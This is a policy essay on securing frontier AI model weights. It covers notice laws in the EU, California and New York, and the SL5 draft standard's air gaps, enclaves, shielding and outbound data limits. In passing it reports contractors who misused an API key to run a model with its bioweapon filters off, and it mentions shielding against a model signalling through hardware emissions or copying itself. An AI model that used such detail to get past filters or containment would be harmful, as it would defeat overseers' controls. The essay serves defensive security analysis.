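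Outsiders also have trouble checking the minimum protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers. It reports that the company has begun two "moonshot" research projects, which the policy describes as a search for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. In 2024 Anthropic listed planned measures in more detail, without binding itself to them. They included temporary rather than standing access to weights, and fake weights that would trigger an alarm if someone accessed them. A hospital can use the same method to protect patient records, by creating a fake chart for an invented celebrity.

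### Laws that cover weights

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes what this involves, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

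Signatories to the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given its model's abilities. This minimum excludes leading states unless the developer concludes that its model would attract them. The code's other measures include encrypting weights, restricting interfaces and protecting against a model that copies itself. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents and impose fines, and it sent requests about security practices that month. A company that receives a request must explain its practices to an official, which no voluntary policy requires.

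California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a required level of security, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. This makes the promises in the framework legally binding until the developer publishes a change. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so its binding promises may not be the ones in its better-known safety policy.

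New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it has a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

The maximum penalties are far higher in the EU than in California. For a developer with €50 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is €1 billion (2% of turnover) under the GDPR's security articles and €1.5 billion (3%) under the AI Act. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company that compared only the fine with the cost of better security would focus far more on EU law than on California's.

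### Why the two assets need different rules

Personal data is safest when nobody keeps it, so the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more than they need and to delete it when they have finished with it, which Free Mobile failed to do. A developer can delete spare copies of its model weights, but it can't remove half the numbers from the copy that serves customers and still have the same model. For weights, the law can therefore only require fewer copies and better protection.

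Once a person's records leak, they can't get their privacy back. Breach notices mainly help people deal with the consequences. For example, someone who knows that a caller may have their clinic's files can be more suspicious on the phone. This is why the law requires organizations to notify each affected person.

Most people could do nothing with a notice that a model's weights had been stolen. A government might look for the thief, warn power companies or watch for large orders of chips, so it makes sense to notify the government. But this leaves out the people the theft may hurt. A patient whose records are stolen has a relationship with the hospital and, in Europe, a right to compensation. The customers of a power company attacked with a stolen model have no such relationship with the model's developer. If they sued, they would have to show which model the attackers used and that better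 security would have stopped the theft, which would be hard if the thief were a foreign state.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires a hospital to weigh the cost of a security measure against the risk to the people in its files, whose number it knows. An AI developer has to weigh the cost of SL4 security against a harm that may never happen or may affect a whole country. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks both leave that judgement largely to the developer, which also pays for the security.

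### A thief who takes only weights

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights but no personal data, and nobody has been hurt yet. The developer is based in California, sells its model in Europe and New York, and has signed the EU code.

| Rule | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Nobody, if the weights contain no personal data | None |
| HIPAA | Nobody, if the weights contain no patient data | None |
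| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Five days |
| SB 53 | Nobody, unless the theft leads to death or injury | 15 days if it does |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably nobody, on the same condition | 72 hours if it is met |
| US securities rules | Investors, if the company is listed and the theft is material | Four business days after it decides this |

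The American state laws are narrower than they first appear. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a government that quietly used a stolen model for espionage might never trigger the duty to report. If someone were hurt later, the developer would still need to find out that its model was involved. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal law would close this gap by counting the unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is injured.

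The five-day rule in the EU code expressly covers copied weights. Meta, which did not sign the code, could argue that a theft of weights falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because that definition refers to harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

The GDPR entry in the table is less certain than it looks. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if extracting that data is very unlikely. Because models can memorise training data, a developer that couldn't meet this test might have to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours after all. It would be unwise for the hospital discussed earlier to assume that its model trained on patient files is exempt, and HIPAA's notice rule might apply as well.

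If the thief got in through the cloud provider and took patient files, the GDPR would require the provider, as a processor, to tell the hospital without undue delay. The GDPR creates no such duty to a developer whose weights contain no personal data, so the developer would depend on its contract with the provider. If the contract didn't require notice, or allowed a long delay, the developer's own five-day period would not begin until it learned of the theft.

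Serious misuse of a model can fall outside all these notice rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters on dangerous biology. They took no weights or customer data. The public learned of the misuse from a safety report that Anthropic published under its own policy.

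## Whether a commercial cloud can withstand a leading state

A leading state's top-priority operation is the hardest threat for any cloud to withstand. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 describes defences against such an operation. It assumes an attacker of RAND's highest grade, OC5, with about 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

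The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose model may be worth more for in-house research than for answers sold to customers. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

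### The design in the draft standard

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. It is stricter than a firewall, which only filters a connection. The draft requires an air gap around everything a developer uses to build, train and internally run its most sensitive models. The isolated network can span several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

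Within this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated systems that each occupy a single facility. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively. Enclaves at different sites have no direct network link.

Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and larger amounts have to be carried on encrypted drives. The limit depends on the size of the model, so the draft gives no figure. A developer could stay below the limit by sending out only the model's conclusions, without its written reasoning.

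Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. These rules require radio shielding and filtered power, and they ban wireless devices and nearly all windows. The draft also requires a further enclosure around racks that process the weights, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding would also make it harder for a model to send messages by varying the hardware's emissions.

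Two authorised people must be present in the shielded area at all times. Anyone without the highest of five clearance levels, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a constant escort. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights.

### Tampered chips and firmware

In a hardware supply-chain attack, an attacker alters a component before it reaches the customer, so they don't have to get past the data centre's guards. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted shipments of network equipment, added surveillance implants and sent the equipment on. Evidence for a similar Chinese operation is weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had hidden chips on Supermicro server boards used by Apple and Amazon, but all three companies denied it and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

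Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warn that intense demand for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. They also worry about malicious firmware, software built into components that runs beneath the operating system and can survive even when the disk is replaced. In a cloud that rents out whole servers with full control, one customer might leave altered firmware for the next. The provider can check for this between customers, but the next customer has to rely on the provider's check.

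The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical parts, including by X-ray, and for security tests on a sample of AI chips. Sampling works poorly against a careful state. If the state altered ten of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten. The altered chips would still have to get stolen data past the enclave's limit on outbound data.

The small number of AI hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining power, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Developers also have to negotiate security features before the chip maker finishes the design, because these features can't be added to a finished chip.

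### What a cloud provider could offer

The table compares today's shared clouds with a site that a provider might build for one developer.

| Part of the design | Shared commercial cloud | Dedicated site run by a provider | Possible government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | No, since customers connect from outside | Yes | NSA-certified encryption devices |
| Single-facility weight enclaves | Not for models served in several regions | Yes | Little needed |
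| Outbound limit in hardware | Not as a standard service | Yes | Little needed |
| Shielding | Rarely | Yes, if planned before construction | Independent accreditation |
| Two-person access and vetting | Only under the provider's own rules | Yes, but private background checks are limited | Deeper checks and warnings about spies |
| Hardware checks | Only the provider's own | More inspection, but mostly the same chip makers | Trusted factories and anti-tamper technology |

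In 2024, RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not provide even the isolated storage that SL4 requires, though a "boutique" service might. It ruled out any cloud that did not keep the developer's hardware in at least a separate room.

Vetting is the hardest part for a company to manage alone. Thiergart and colleagues have designed a private version of the government's background questionnaire, but they doubt that private checks are enough against a leading state. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called government clearance too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign engineers it can't easily replace.

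There is also no recognised SL5 certificate for a customer to ask for. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief approve a site, but describes the assurance this provides as uncertain. Guo and Tomlinson found no established security standard of any kind for AI data centres. Work on one has begun. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

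### Government cloud regions

Commercial providers already run isolated clouds for governments. Amazon dates its first air-gapped commercial cloud for top-secret work to 2014.

| AWS region | First opened | Data it holds | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovCloud | 2011 | Sensitive but unclassified | Separate from the commercial cloud |
| Secret | 2017 | Up to Secret | Separate from the commercial cloud |
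| Top Secret | 2014 | Up to Top Secret | Separate, with no internet connection |

The descriptions of separation come from heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. The Secret region may be a good starting point for SL5. AWS says the region is authorised under Impact Level 6, the US defence department's cloud standard for secret data, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their complete standard on the same level. But that authorisation does not show that the region has weight enclaves, chips that can block the host's access, or a limit on outbound data based on a model's size.

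These regions are also getting more computing power and more kinds of customer. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in its three types of government region, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon says a newer service gives defence contractors classified cloud access for their own workloads for the first time. An AI developer with defence contracts might be able to use it, though perhaps not for its commercial research.

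Putting a model in a classified region does not necessarily protect its weights. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude at Impact Level 6 on AWS. The isolation mainly protected the agencies' prompts, because the public could buy access to the same models and a thief could look for the weights in an ordinary data centre instead.

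### Selling access to an isolated model

A simple argument suggests that commercial sales and SL5 are incompatible:

1. Customers need an outside connection to the model.
2. SL5 forbids outside connections.
3. So weights that serve the public cannot have SL5 protection.

The second premise is true of the draft, which allows no publicly accessible components in the isolated network. In 2025 Thiergart still listed whether inference could continue under SL5 as an open question. The draft permits inference for the developer's own use. RAND's exemption for weights in production changes their label but doesn't make them more secure, and RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

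The first premise is too broad. An intelligence agency could use a model from inside the same closed network, and a drug company might accept answers delivered on a drive the next day. But someone who wants an immediate answer on their phone needs an outside connection, so the argument holds for the mass market.

The developer could respond by selling a weaker model and keeping its best one isolated. This is much more practical for a developer whose best model justifies its cost through research than for a company that depends on subscriptions, since competitors may sell their best models. The developer could release the isolated model once it has a better one, although a model that can help build weapons would still be dangerous.

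Even SL4 would be very restrictive for the public model. RAND's suggested benchmark for that level is that the total data leaving a protected site each year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 137 megabytes a day, enough to send ten pages of text to about 4,600 customers. Even this limit might not stop a patient state, which could extract the weights in 15 months if it could compress them 16-fold and use all the outgoing traffic.

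Some of RAND's experts considered such limits an extremely useful way to prevent theft without much harm to customers, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate use.

Re-checking the model's answers would allow a larger service. If re-checking leaves only 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft, a developer who wants a compressed copy to take at least five years to leak could send out about 6.8 gigabytes a day, enough for nearly 230,000 customers at ten pages each. But a thief who no longer cared about being caught could use all the traffic and finish in about nine days, so the developer would have to cut the connection before then. A service with 100 million daily users can't operate under either limit.

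### Preparing early and what it would cost

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US should prepare SL5 now without requiring anyone to use it yet. He writes that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI models from leading states, the country would be years away from being able to protect them. Preparing the tools does not in itself slow AI research, and it gives a future government or developer a choice it wouldn't otherwise have.

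This is a strong case for starting work on the buildings and chips, which nobody can produce in an emergency, but it is weaker on when to apply the protection. If a developer decides that a model needs SL5 only after training it, a state may already have stolen the weights, and moving the model to a shielded building won't undo the theft. Nevo suggests small pilot sites that could take in such models at short notice. These would shorten the exposure, but a developer that expects a model to be dangerous should train it under SL5 from the start.

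Meeting SL5 would slow research. Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues admit that their limit on enclaves may make such training infeasible. They mention the idea of carrying updates between sites on drives once a day. Thiergart also expects that the strict separation of information common in government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies, and doubts that their engineers would agree to move to data centres in the desert.

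The cost would favour rich companies if each had to build its own secure facility. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them and run them with private partners, as it does some national laboratories. A $30 billion facility would cost about 11% of what Anthropic has committed to its three main clouds, so a few developers might be able to build one alone. Smaller companies would need space in a government facility, and the government could then influence which companies worked on the most capable models.

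If only one developer accepted these delays, it would also fall behind its competitors. This is one reason Nevo doubts that the market will produce enough security. A common requirement would remove much of the disadvantage relative to other American companies, but not relative to foreign ones.

### Whether any file in daily use is safe

The RAND experts who doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation have a point. People have to maintain the machines, install software and use the model, and any of them might make a mistake or work for a spy. Companies under commercial pressure may also adopt a cheaper version of a strict measure and treat it as equivalent.

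A theft from the CIA supports this view. In 2016 an employee copied a large store of the agency's hacking tools from a closed network, and WikiLeaks published many of them the next year. An internal CIA review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The size of a full set of frontier weights could fall within that range. The review also concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if he had secretly given the files to a foreign state.

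But the same review found that staff shared administrator passwords and the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The SL5 draft is designed to prevent this kind of theft by never leaving anyone alone with the machines and requiring more than one person to approve a large transfer. The case shows that an air gap alone is not enough, but not that the full set of measures would fail.

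Nobody has tested the full set of defenses, so confident estimates in either direction are guesses. A site's chance of holding out also falls as more states attack it. If it had an 80% chance of holding out against one leading state for two years, it would have about a 51% chance against three that tried independently.

A defence that may eventually fail can still be worth having. A state can run only a handful of such operations at a time, and a state that needs three years to steal a model may find it obsolete. Thiergart similarly says that defenders can at least make attacks far more expensive. But a delay isn't enough for a model whose theft would be catastrophic at any time, and in that case the sceptics' view is a reason not to build the model.

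### Large providers as defenders and as targets

Most organisations would be less secure if they left the large clouds. RAND finds that using modern providers gives organisations many protections, and advises those with modest security budgets against building their own tools. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can employ specialists who track foreign intelligence services, which a hospital can't do. They also buy enough hardware to influence the companies that make it, and Amazon and Google design their own AI chips.

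A shared cloud can be well defended against ordinary criminals and still be vulnerable to a leading state. Such a state can justify spending far more to attack a provider that holds thousands of customers' files than to attack any one of those customers. Storm-0558, for example, used one stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations. FAI warns that a break-in at the management layer of an AI data centre can spread across a whole cluster. A provider's skills would therefore be most useful at a dedicated site whose management systems have no connection to the provider's public cloud.

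### National databases of records

A security-clearance database is the strongest candidate for SL5 protection among collections of personal records. It can identify people with access to secrets and describe their debts, relatives and past mistakes, and much of this information stays useful for decades. China-based hackers have already stolen such files from the US Office of Personnel Management, so leading states are clearly interested in them.

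Isolation also suits this database better than it suits a public AI model. Only investigators and a limited number of officials need to read the files, and they can work in secure buildings. Applicants have to submit forms from outside, but a one-way link can carry these in without letting anything out. If the database held 20 million one-megabyte files and investigators needed 5,000 a day, stealing the whole database would take about 11 years under an outbound limit of 5 gigabytes a day. A thief could still take 5,000 files on the first day, so investigators' access should also be limited to the cases assigned to them.

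A national health database would be much harder to isolate. In a country of 60 million people with a million medical appointments a day, clinics would need about a terabyte of records daily. A thief who could copy data at that rate would have every file in 60 days. A stricter limit on outgoing data could keep a doctor from seeing an unconscious patient's allergies.

Copies of patient records made for medical research are easier to isolate than the working database, because researchers rarely need to take anyone's file away. England's health service has secure environments where approved researchers analyse patient data and take out only checked results, much as a weight enclave releases answers but not weights. A country could isolate such copies more strongly without delaying anyone's treatment. Shielded walls for the working database would be a poor use of money while hundreds of thousands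 of staff could still open a minister's file with a password.
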